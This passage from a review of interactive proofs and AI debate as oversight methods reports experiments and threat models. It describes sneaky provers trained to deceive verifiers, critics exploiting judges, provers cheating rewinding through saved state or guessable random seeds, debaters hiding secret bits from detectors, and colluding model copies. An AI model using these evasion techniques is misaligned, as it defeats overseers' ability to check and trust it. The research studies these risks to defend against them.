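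If questions do depend on earlier answers, the prover can no longer show that it has the right questions without involving the judge. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into d levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The prover first sends a checksum of each level's list. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, so two different lists that are both close to the correct one never have the same checksum. This leaves the prover only one possible list at each level. The protocol then works back from the last level to the first, using one proof of proximity per level.

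The third protocol is much more efficient because it uses cryptography. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The prover hashes each entry of its list, then repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, and sends that one to the verifier. To reveal one entry out of 10,000 later, the prover sends the entry with 14 of the intermediate fingerprints, and the verifier checks it by recomputing the final one. The prover also gives a short proof that it knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. The verifier then makes 2/ε spot checks, which is 20 if ε is 0.1.

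The last protocol doesn't need a robust computation, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. The prover encodes all the questions in one polynomial, G, whose value at 1 is the first question, at 2 the second, and so on. It encodes the answers in another polynomial, F, which should equal the oracle's value at G(z) for every field element z. After committing to both, the prover proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier draws a random u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle for its value at G(u). If any answer is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial at nearly every point, so the verifier almost always catches the error with this single query. As with other low-degree extensions, a database operator could answer the query, but a person could not.

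The table shows how the resource requirements grow, leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the desired security level. The input length is n, the number of oracle queries is ℓ, and the depth of the circuit that carries out the computation is D.

| Protocol | Works against | Oracle queries by the verifier | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | any prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
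| Robust, d levels of questions | any prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with hash functions | provers with limited time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited time | 1 | n | log n |

In the first two protocols, the verifier saves judgements but may not save computing time. For a million questions, a depth of 20 and ε = 0.1, the term εℓD is 2 million steps, more than it takes to count a million answers. The verifier can reduce this term by treating the computation as less robust than it is. Setting ε = 0.001 lowers it to 20,000 steps but raises the number of judgements from about 10 to about 1,000, which is usually not worthwhile if people make the judgements.

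The first two protocols have *statistical soundness*, which means that even a prover with unlimited computing power can get a false claim accepted only with small probability. The other two have *computational soundness*, which means that the guarantee covers only provers that run in polynomial time. A prover with enough computing power could cheat by finding two lists of answers with the same hash fingerprint, then using one for its proof and the other for the spot checks. Many such lists must exist, because a 256-bit fingerprint has only 2^256 possible values, while there are 2^10,000 ways to answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The protocol relies on the assumption that finding two is too hard. The protocol for low-degree oracles also relies on the assumption that it is hard to find short solutions to certain systems of equations, which is a lattice problem.

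Guan and colleagues question whether it is wise to base AI oversight on such assumptions. They point to AI-discovered proofs from October 2026 against the exponential-time hypothesis, and to an algorithm that, if those proofs hold, solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. Much of today's internet encryption depends on that problem being hard. Neither result is an attack on hash functions, but if AI systems can find such results, it is risky to rely on a problem staying too hard for a very capable prover.

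### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

If the prover is an AI model on the verifier's own computer, the verifier can hold it to one list without cryptography by saving the model's state and restoring it later. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that does this a *rewindable interactive proof*.

The verifier saves the model's state just after the model has drawn up its list. It asks for entry 17, restores the saved state, and asks for entry 4,205, so the model answers the second question with no trace of the first. The saved state therefore fixes the model's answer to every possible question, which commits the model as firmly as if it had sent the whole list in advance. Cross-examination in a debate achieves the same with separate copies of a debater. Guan and colleagues show that a single rewindable prover is as powerful as several provers who cannot communicate with one another.

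The protocol follows the plan of list, proof and spot checks. The prover records the judge's answers and the output of every gate in the circuit, then encodes this record with an error-correcting code. The verifier reads a few places in the encoding to check that the record is consistent and ends in the claimed result, resetting the prover before each request. Finally, the verifier picks random questions to the judge, recovers them and their claimed answers from the encoding, and checks those answers with the judge.

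The verifier can accept a false result in three ways. An inconsistent record may pass the first check, the verifier may recover an entry incorrectly, or the spot checks may miss all the wrong answers. The first two each have a probability of at most 1/12 and the third at most 1/6, so the total is at most 1/3.

The theorem guarantees the following for a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates that is ε-robust on the given input. It assumes that each question to the oracle is short, and the figures again omit constants and logarithms.

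- An honest prover always gets a correct output accepted.
- No prover that the verifier can rewind gets an incorrect output accepted with probability above 1/3, even if it has unlimited computing power.
- The verifier takes time n + m + 1/ε and asks the oracle 1/ε questions.
- The honest prover takes time n + m + S + 1/ε, little more than the computation itself.
- The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n + m + S.

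With ε = 0.1, one run takes 18 judgments. The verifier can restore the prover to its initial state and repeat the protocol, so the prover cannot learn from earlier runs. Thirteen runs, or 234 judgments, reduce the error to below one in a million.

Before the first run, the verifier has to read the whole circuit and store an encoded description of it, which takes about as long as running the circuit once. It cannot skip this step in general, because two circuits that differ in one gate may give different results. The verifier can reuse the description for every later input, so the method saves work when the same procedure is checked many times, for example when training an AI system on thousands of similar tasks. If the circuit has a short description, the verifier can work from that instead.

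The verifier's running time does not grow with the number of questions or the depth of the circuit, as it does in the protocols of Chen and colleagues that are safe against any prover. However, the guarantee covers only provers that the verifier can fully restore.

### Counting votes on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They borrowed the judge from the debate experiment of Irving and colleagues, a small neural network that identifies a digit from a few of its pixels. The version Guan and colleagues used is given six pixels and is right 59.4 percent of the time.

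This network served as the oracle. Given six pixels of an image and a digit, such as 5, it answers "yes" if it classifies the image as that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random choices of six pixels from the same image and reports whether more than half of the answers are "yes". The prover must convince the verifier of the result.

The researchers took the first 50 test images for which a vote with 256 sets of pixels accepted the right digit and was at least 1/8-robust. They then increased the number of sets in steps up to 2^26, or about 67 million. They left out one image at the second-largest size and three at the largest because those images had too few different sets. Each run had to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

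| Questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asks | Time to run the computation directly | Verifier's time, relative to that | Prover's time, relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 59 |

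These figures are medians over the images. The number of questions the verifier asked hardly changed (the median was about 76 at most sizes) because the votes were about equally robust at every size, with ε between 0.30 and 0.32. If 31 percent of the answers are wrong, 77 random checks miss all of them with probability below 2^−41. At the largest size, the verifier asked about 840,000 times fewer questions than the computation used.

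The verifier was faster than direct evaluation only when there were about seven million questions or more. At the largest size, it took 12% as long as direct evaluation, while the prover took about 60 times as long, or 0.9 seconds. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the researchers had computed the network's answers beforehand, so each question was a table lookup that took about a quarter of a nanosecond. If people needed a minute for each question, 65,536 questions would take them about 1,092 hours, while the verifier's 76 would take about an hour and a quarter.

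The experiment measures the protocol's overhead, but it doesn't show that this task needs a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, from a random sample of about the same size. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the tested circuits did neither.

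In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues compared their prover's speed with that of Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system of the type that blockchains use. Flock proves that a computer has correctly calculated a large batch of hash values. It starts from the same kind of encoded record and secures it with hash functions so that the prover can send a single message that anyone can check. They kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced the hash functions with rewinding. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. On the largest batch, about a million calculations, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

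Part of the gain comes from a lower security target. Someone trying to cheat Flock can make repeated attempts in private until one passes, so Flock aims to make successful cheating take about 2^128 units of work. A rewindable prover gets one attempt, in front of the verifier, so an error of about 2^−40 is small enough. The prover also saves work because it needs no hashes and can wait to finish encoding a part of the record until the verifier asks for it. This experiment involved no oracle, so it did not measure the cost of human judgements.

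### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave it to future work to determine which realistic tasks can be made robust this way.

Redundancy doesn't always make a dishonest prover easier to catch. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all of its 1,000 clauses are, so a single judgement can decide the outcome. If nine lawyers judge each clause by majority vote and all nine reject one clause, a dishonest prover has to reverse only five of the 9,000 answers to get the contract accepted. The verifier would need about 2,700 random checks to have a five-in-six chance of catching this, whereas asking one lawyer about every clause takes 1,000 questions. The extra opinions make each verdict more reliable, but they also make the decisive answers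 a smaller fraction of the total.

Guan and colleagues describe a task with the same difficulty, in which an AI system reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A single page may prove a violation, so the answer can depend on how the judge reads that page. Robustness is more plausible when the answer rests on many pieces of evidence, such as when grading the overall quality of a long text or finding out what most readers think of it.

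The verifier also has to know how robust the computation is. In the MNIST experiment, the researchers could calculate ε exactly because they had all the answers in advance, and they used it to choose the number of checks. A verifier that depends on the prover doesn't have those answers. If it assumes a clear majority and the vote is close, the protocol is no longer sound. For example, if 499 of 1,000 readers find a text clear, a prover can turn this into a majority by changing two answers, and 11 checks would catch a changed answer only about 2 percent of the time.

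Honest provers can also be rejected. The theorems let the prover consult the oracle as often as it likes, but an AI system with a human judge has to predict most of the answers. Because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch, a prover that predicts the judge correctly 99 percent of the time would pass 76 checks only about 47 percent of the time, even though its conclusion is right. A judge who answers the same question differently on different days causes the same problem. The verifier could allow a few mismatches if the computation is robust to them, but it would then need more checks to tell honest errors from lies.

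### What the verifier must control and describe

Guan and colleagues stress that the protocol is sound only if rewinding restores all of the prover's storage. An AI agent that can write to a file or send a message to another computer could record each request before the verifier restores it. It could then use that record to give a false list for the proof and a true one for the spot checks. The verifier must therefore cut the model off from such channels and restore everything that affects its answers, including the source of its random numbers.

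A company that runs the model on its own computers can restore it to a saved state, for example by using a virtual machine. A customer who reaches the model over the internet cannot tell whether the provider has restored it, and would have to trust the provider or special hardware. Restoring a model also takes time because the computer has to copy the model's state. The published measurements exclude this time, although the verifier restores the prover before every request.

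All of these protocols also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation but lacks the time to run it. This is reasonable for the contract, where the procedure is to ask a lawyer about every clause and combine the verdicts. But people will also want to use AI for tasks they have no procedure for, such as devising a new scientific theory. They may still be able to describe how to check the result, in which case the prover can prove that its work passes the check. Chen and colleagues leave open whether protocols can exist for tasks where the verifier has no description at all.

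## Experiments with trained provers and debaters

In a theorem, the honest prover follows a strategy that someone has written down. A neural network has to learn its strategy from examples or rewards, and in most experiments the verifier is a neural network too. A badly trained prover only makes an interactive proof fail for some true claims, but a badly trained verifier may accept false ones.

### Learning to prove answers to a fixed verifier

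*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) kept the verifier fixed and trained only the prover. Given two numbers up to 10,000, the prover had to find their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. To prove it, the prover supplies two more numbers, here 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 · 212 − 1 · 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs.

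No false answer can pass. Any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of their greatest common divisor, 53, so a number that is such a sum and also divides both inputs must be 53. An answer of 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. An answer of 1 fails because 1 isn't a multiple of 53, so no multiples of 212 and 159 add up to it.

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model (6.3 million parameters) in several ways. In the first, the model imitated proofs that the verifier accepts. In the second, after the same imitation, it produced its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. In the third, the example proofs also showed some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor. They tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

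| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then feedback from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For more than 38 percent of the pairs, the model that only imitated proofs gave the right answer but could not prove it. Training with feedback from the verifier helped, but it took over a month on one GPU, while a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

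Soundness follows from a fact about whole numbers, so the verifier accepts no wrong answer, even from a model that is untrained, badly trained, or trained to deceive. Training only affects how often the verifier accepts a correct answer. The 96 percent is an average over pairs drawn the same way as the training examples, and the model might fail more often on other pairs.

The experiment tests only the simplest kind of proof, the written proof that NP allows, in which the verifier asks no questions and tosses no coins. The definitions and training methods also cover proofs with many rounds of random questions if a sound verifier is available, but nobody has one for the lawyer's view of a contract.

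### A verifier that learns

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the verifier as well. Their provers wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and the verifier, a much smaller language model, estimated whether each was correct. One large model played both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers and then trained the provers against it.

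Here soundness does depend on training. Kirchner and colleagues define it as resistance to any prover from the same family of models, but they could only measure resistance to the attacks they tried. They trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the training steps until one found convincing wrong solutions. When the verifier's pretraining had used a thousandth as much compute as the prover's, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fourth round. With a verifier ten times larger, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. A longer attack might have succeeded, and Kirchner and colleagues call their tests far from complete.

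As training went on, human contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's work, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training that made honest solutions easier to check thus also seems to have made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, though people found that model's solutions hard to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model, a "translator", to turn the solver's answers into proofs that the verifier can check.

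### Debate and one-prover protocols in the same framework

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares debate directly with one-prover protocols. The verifier learns when to accept and, if the protocol allows questions, what to ask. The table lists the five main protocols, the problems each could decide with ideal players, and how much each helped the verifier in two experiments. MA is a version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins.

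| Protocol | Provers | Ideal power | Graph task | Code task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | one | NP | no gain | modest gain |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | two | MA | not compared | modest gain |
| Debate | two, with opposite goals | PSPACE | no gain | modest gain |
| One-prover questioning | one | PSPACE | nearly perfect on isomorphic pairs | about 11% |
| Two-prover questioning | two, with the same goal, kept apart | NEXP | no gain | about 11% |

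For the single-prover setting, Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a learned verifier and prover form a valid interactive proof exactly when they reach an approximate equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover chooses the best reply. The verifier must choose the strategy that minimizes its error on the worst input.

Training usually minimises a verifier's average error rather than its worst-case error. A verifier that always accepts one particular faulty program and judges 999 others correctly has an average error of 0.1 percent, but a prover that knows about the faulty program can fool it every time. Hammond and Adam-Day describe ways to train for the worst case but did not use them in these experiments.

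#### Comparing graphs

In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic. The dataset had 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each. The verifier's network had two layers for reading the graphs and the prover's had five. Each layer lets a network take in connections one step further from a point, so the prover could tell apart graphs that the verifier could not.

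Only the protocol in which the verifier questions a single prover helped. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to a simple strategy that suits the task. The verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks the prover for a similar vertex in the other. If the prover can find one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The verifier can't ask questions in the single-message protocol, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the general merits of debate.

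The strategy is also unsound for some graphs. In the hexagon and the pair of triangles discussed earlier, every point has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours, and so on. A verifier that compares points in this way would find a match for every point, although the graphs are not isomorphic.

The prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to learn how to question it.

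#### Checking programs

The second experiment used larger models and a more realistic task. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program solved a programming problem. The provers were copies of the stronger GPT-4o. For each of 4,877 problems, the researchers used one correct program written by a person and one in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug changed seven characters.

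In one-prover questioning, the prover always argued that the program was correct, whether or not it was. In debate, one prover argued for accepting the program and the other for rejecting it. The researchers trained provers and verifiers for eight rounds, each time on the conversations that had earned them a reward.

All five protocols improved on a verifier trained alone, and questioning one or two provers helped most. The researchers also looked for systematic mistakes, which repetition can't correct, by running each test case ten times and counting the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols led to far fewer of these mistakes than the verifier made alone, and two-prover questioning led to the fewest.

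Debate did less well because its verifier rejected too many correct programs. The prover arguing for rejection has to allege only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. In theory this imbalance does no harm, because the verifier checks the alleged bug and dismisses it if it is false. But the verifier in this experiment, GPT-4o-mini, often had to rely on the provers' arguments. In one debate before training, a prover attacked a program whose output was supposed to have medians averaging between 3 and 5. It listed ten medians for a sample output as evidence. They average 4.4, which is within the limits, but the verifier rejected the program.

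The training method made this bias worse. The verifier learned only from its correct verdicts, and since it rejected most programs, most of those verdicts were rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day then tried a different method. They replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in 80 percent of the examples at first, and gradually lowered that share to zero. This reduced systematic mistakes in every protocol. Debate did particularly well, and its average accuracy also rose. The gap between debate and one-prover questioning in the first results therefore reflects the training method at least as much as the protocols.

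### Why a persuasive adviser is not an interactive proof

Most experiments on debate have compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate beat consultancy there because the debaters could quote the passages that mattered. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found that debate still beat consultancy but added little to what the judge could do alone. They suggested this was partly because they had not trained their debaters for debate.

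A consultant is a single prover, but the judge has no random test that a false claim is likely to fail. If a consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and argues equally well for both, the judge learns nothing from the arguments. A prover in Shamir's protocol could be assigned sides in the same way, but however persuasive it was, the verifier would accept every true formula that it defended honestly and almost always reject a false one. Experiments in which debate beats consultancy therefore don't show that debate beats interactive proofs.

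Letting the judge ask questions doesn't fix this if the judge can't evaluate the answers. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model defends an answer while another, the verifier, challenges it over several rounds and then accepts or rejects it. Enough rounds would almost certainly expose a false claim if each round had a fair chance of doing so. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the verifier lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, and its verdicts were little better than chance.

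More recent comparisons also suggest that the result depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone, on subjects where researchers can check the answers, and reports that debate helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human judges and weaker AI judges. If that difference holds up, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate would help people.

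### Using debate to train models

The 2018 proposal was to train AI systems on the judge's verdicts. This tests the judge more severely than a single debate does, because rewarding a model for winning favors arguments that persuade this particular judge, whether or not they are sound.

Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* studies this pressure without changing any model's weights. For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model scored the results. Choosing the highest-scoring solutions imitates a proposer trained to win, and choosing the most damaging criticisms imitates a trained critic. The procedure took about 52,500 model calls per question, so the main experiments covered only 28 questions.

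On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles, the judge's score was already a good guide, and a reply again helped. On mathematical proofs in Lean, a critic helped but a reply hurt, and giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

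Choosing the best criticisms made almost no difference over using ordinary ones. This is surprising given the theory, in which the verifier relies on Bob to play as well as possible. But the researchers note that their method could not detect small effects, and that a better critic may matter only against a proposer that has learned to beat an ordinary one. Their critics also wrote without private reasoning, and often alleged and withdrew several bugs before finding the real one, by which time the judge no longer accepted their claims.

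Experiments that do train the models have given mixed results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models on verdicts from an AI judge, reports that debate raised their peak accuracy and prevented the decline that otherwise followed. It also describes an experiment on mathematical reasoning in which the model that proposed answers became more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, which make the judge reject correct answers if it believes them.

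### Training prover-estimator debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. The questions were about long passages of text and had known answers. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct and continued with one subclaim at a time. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the last subclaim in place of a human.

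Alice and Bob both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. The researchers trained Bob to bring his probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts, with a penalty equal to the square of the difference, so a probability of 0.5 always led to a penalty of 0.25. They rewarded Alice for exposing Bob's errors and for reaching correct answers. They updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth, for up to 100 rounds.

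Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and his penalties varied widely from round to round. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model barely changed. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters also showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave almost all of them a probability near 0.5.

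Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation: the rewards favour honesty if both sides play optimally, but training doesn't lead the models to play that way. They say the problems reinforced one another. Incoherent subclaims made the verdicts unreliable, so it was harder for Bob to learn, and his erratic probabilities gave Alice little to learn from.

The evidence for a failure of training is strong, but the evidence about the incentives is weaker. According to the abstract, the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator, yet Alice hardly changed, so she can't have learned to do this. She was updated only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a run of 100 rounds. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. They didn't test whether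 the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, which is its main purpose.

Another reason to expect slow learning is that the theory guarantees an honest Alice only a small reward, which noisy verdicts could easily hide. Guan and Hou suggest starting with subclaims that a program can check, training Bob separately until his probabilities are reliable, and only then training Alice against him.

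## What each model requires one to assume about a more capable AI

Suppose a verifier has accepted an answer from an AI system far more capable than itself, and someone has to decide whether to act on it. After an interactive proof, the argument for relying on the answer is:

1. The question has a complete formal statement, such as a quantified formula.
2. The verifier ran its program correctly.
3. The prover could not predict the verifier's random numbers.
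4. The verifier accepted, so the formal statement is true, except with a small, known probability.
5. The formal statement means what we wanted to ask.
6. So the answer to our question is right.

After a debate, it is:

1. The debaters want opposite verdicts.
2. The debater on the true side can find a winning strategy and uses it.
3. The debaters are about equally able, so neither can win with a lie that the other fails to refute.
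4. The judge answers the last small question correctly.
5. So the winner's answer is right.

The argument from an interactive proof requires almost no assumptions about the prover, only that it can't interfere with the verifier or predict its random numbers. The argument from debate depends mainly on the AI systems' goals and abilities.

### What can go wrong with a proof

People can check most of an interactive proof's assumptions before the prover sends its first message. Chen and colleagues point out that the classical theorems require a computation with an exact mathematical definition. A question about Go meets this requirement, unlike a lawyer's opinion of a contract.

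The verifier's program is short, and several teams could write it independently and compare results. However, soundness "against any prover" assumes that the prover can only send messages and can't change the verifier's program or read its memory. Irving and colleagues raise the same worry about debate, where a strong enough debater might hack the system so that both sides win forever.

The verifier needs random numbers that the prover can't predict. Dice provide them, but many programs compute theirs from a short starting value, the seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. If the verifier works with a 19-digit prime, its first draw is almost certainly enough to identify the seed. The prover then knows every later draw and can choose false polynomials that give the correct values at those points. A longer seed stops ordinary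 computers, but a prover with unlimited computing power could still find it.

The hardest premise to check is that the formula expresses the question we wanted to ask. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. A formula for the same choice might list prices, dates and temperatures. If its author forgot about passports, a prover could give a flawless proof that Bali is best even if the traveller couldn't get a passport in time. In a debate, Alice has a reason to bring up the passport even if nobody thought of it beforehand.

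### Whether the judge gets the last question right

A debate can bring in such considerations only if the judge assesses them correctly. Irving and colleagues worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on facts that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

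The last question in a debate may contain words the judge doesn't know. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They still dispute whether the free functor is unique. A judge who knows basic mathematics can see that this follows from the points already agreed, without knowing what a functor is. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

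Language models already try to mislead judges in simpler ways. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes transcripts in which dishonest debaters used fake evidence and an overconfident tone. These tricks don't work in the PSPACE theorem, where the judge checks the final point itself, but they can mislead a judge who has to take a debater's word for it.

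### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The case for debate rests on a 2018 claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Their own evidence came from two games. In one, two debaters took turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which was a neural network like the one in the vote-counting experiment. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9 percent of the images if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and on 74.4 percent if the liar could change its answer.

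Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. For instance, a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest debater couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. The difficulty of lying therefore depended on what evidence the rules allowed.

In the other game, human players debated whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally. On harder questions, a debater can sometimes hide a flaw where its opponent can't find it, as in obfuscated arguments.

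*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies debaters who care mostly about having their own answer chosen and only slightly about whether the human is right. There are two possible answers, and the debaters announce theirs one after the other. If they disagree, each presents evidence, and the human adds it up without considering why the debaters selected it.

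With two debaters, both state whichever answer is easier to support, even if the difference is small, because a debater that chose the other answer would lose to an opponent that chose the easier one. Debaters that would mildly prefer the human to be wrong still state the truth if it is easier to support, and debaters that mildly wish the human well still state the falsehood if that is easier.

Adding a third debater reverses both results. The human now hears more evidence for whichever answer two debaters support, and this outweighs the small difference in how easy the answers are to support. The debaters' mild preference about the human then determines the outcome.

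In all these cases the debaters agree, so there is no debate for the human to judge. They may agree on a falsehood, even though agreement between rivals is normally reassuring. The model's human is unusually naive, and a judge who asked what the debaters had left out might do better. Still, competition alone doesn't favour the truth in this model, because whether the debaters state the truth can depend on whether there is an odd or even number of them.

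Kovařík and Carey found that even in a very simple model of debate, debaters have reasons to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore set a demanding standard for debate protocols. A protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. In an equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and answering "almost all" questions correctly still allows errors on rare ones, where errors may matter most.

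### Honest arguments that serve another purpose

A debater can win by telling the truth and still use the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she chooses, from plenty of accurate evidence, the pieces that suggest the owners neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

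In what Holland and colleagues call *task-admissible latent optimisation*, the debater pursues a hidden aim as far as it can while keeping its performance on the official task above a set level. They present this as a threat model, a description of what a debater could do, and don't claim that it is an equilibrium or that training produces it.

A mathematical test of the idea uses the debate about random processes, in which Alice states the probability of each next bit and Bob may object. Alice wants to reveal a secret bit, so she raises all her probabilities slightly if it is 1 and lowers them slightly if it is 0. Bob has to tolerate small errors because he can only estimate the true probabilities from samples.

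For a process with K = 1, the least sensitive kind that the theorem covers, Alice can shift each probability by almost 1/2,400 while changing her chance of winning by less than 1.4 percentage points. A single round reveals almost nothing, but the information adds up over many rounds, just as about a million tosses are enough to detect that a coin lands heads 50.1 percent of the time. Ignoring constants, one secret bit from Alice becomes readable after about six million rounds. By comparison, the contract check with 10,000 clauses took 134 million steps.

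The remedy lets Bob also object to a persistent drift. The verifier averages Alice's signed errors over a window of recent rounds, so random errors mostly cancel but a constant shift remains. A window of about 256 rounds is enough to expose a shift of 1/2,400. Alice then wins with probability at most 1/150 if she shifts her numbers, and at least 3/5 if she is honest and her claim is true.

This remedy requires the verifier to check hundreds of rounds instead of one. It also catches only a shift that keeps the same direction. Alice could raise her probabilities in even rounds and lower them in odd ones if her bit is 1, and do the opposite if it is 0. The average error would be close to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the bit. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the strategy they studied and does not ensure that the transcript is free of hidden information.

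Shamir's protocol leaves a prover much less freedom. Once the formula, the prime and the random numbers are fixed, each round has only one correct polynomial to send. A prover that sends a different one to convey a message will almost certainly fail the proof.

### Whether two copies of a model are independent

Using the same model for both debaters is the easiest way to make them equally able. Speaking first or last may still give one an advantage, so Irving and colleagues propose having both speak at once or playing each debate twice with the order swapped. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of a judge.

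However, if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and Alice believes something false, Bob probably believes it too and has no reason to object. A debate between copies is therefore better at exposing lies than honest mistakes.

Copies of the same AI may also share aims. In a debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so they compete for the score, but they can still cooperate on other aims. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns defending the true answer. If both play to win, whoever has the true side wins, so each wins half of the debates. If both lose on purpose whenever they have the true side, every verdict is wrong, but each still wins half of the debates.

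The score discourages such a pact, because Bob would gain by playing to win while Alice kept losing for him, and training should reward him for it. Irving and colleagues note that repeating this kind of game doesn't change the best way to play it. The danger arises if both debaters want something from the verdicts more than they want to win. Giving both debaters extra reward when they seem honest would make matters worse, because they could then earn it by telling the same consistent lie.

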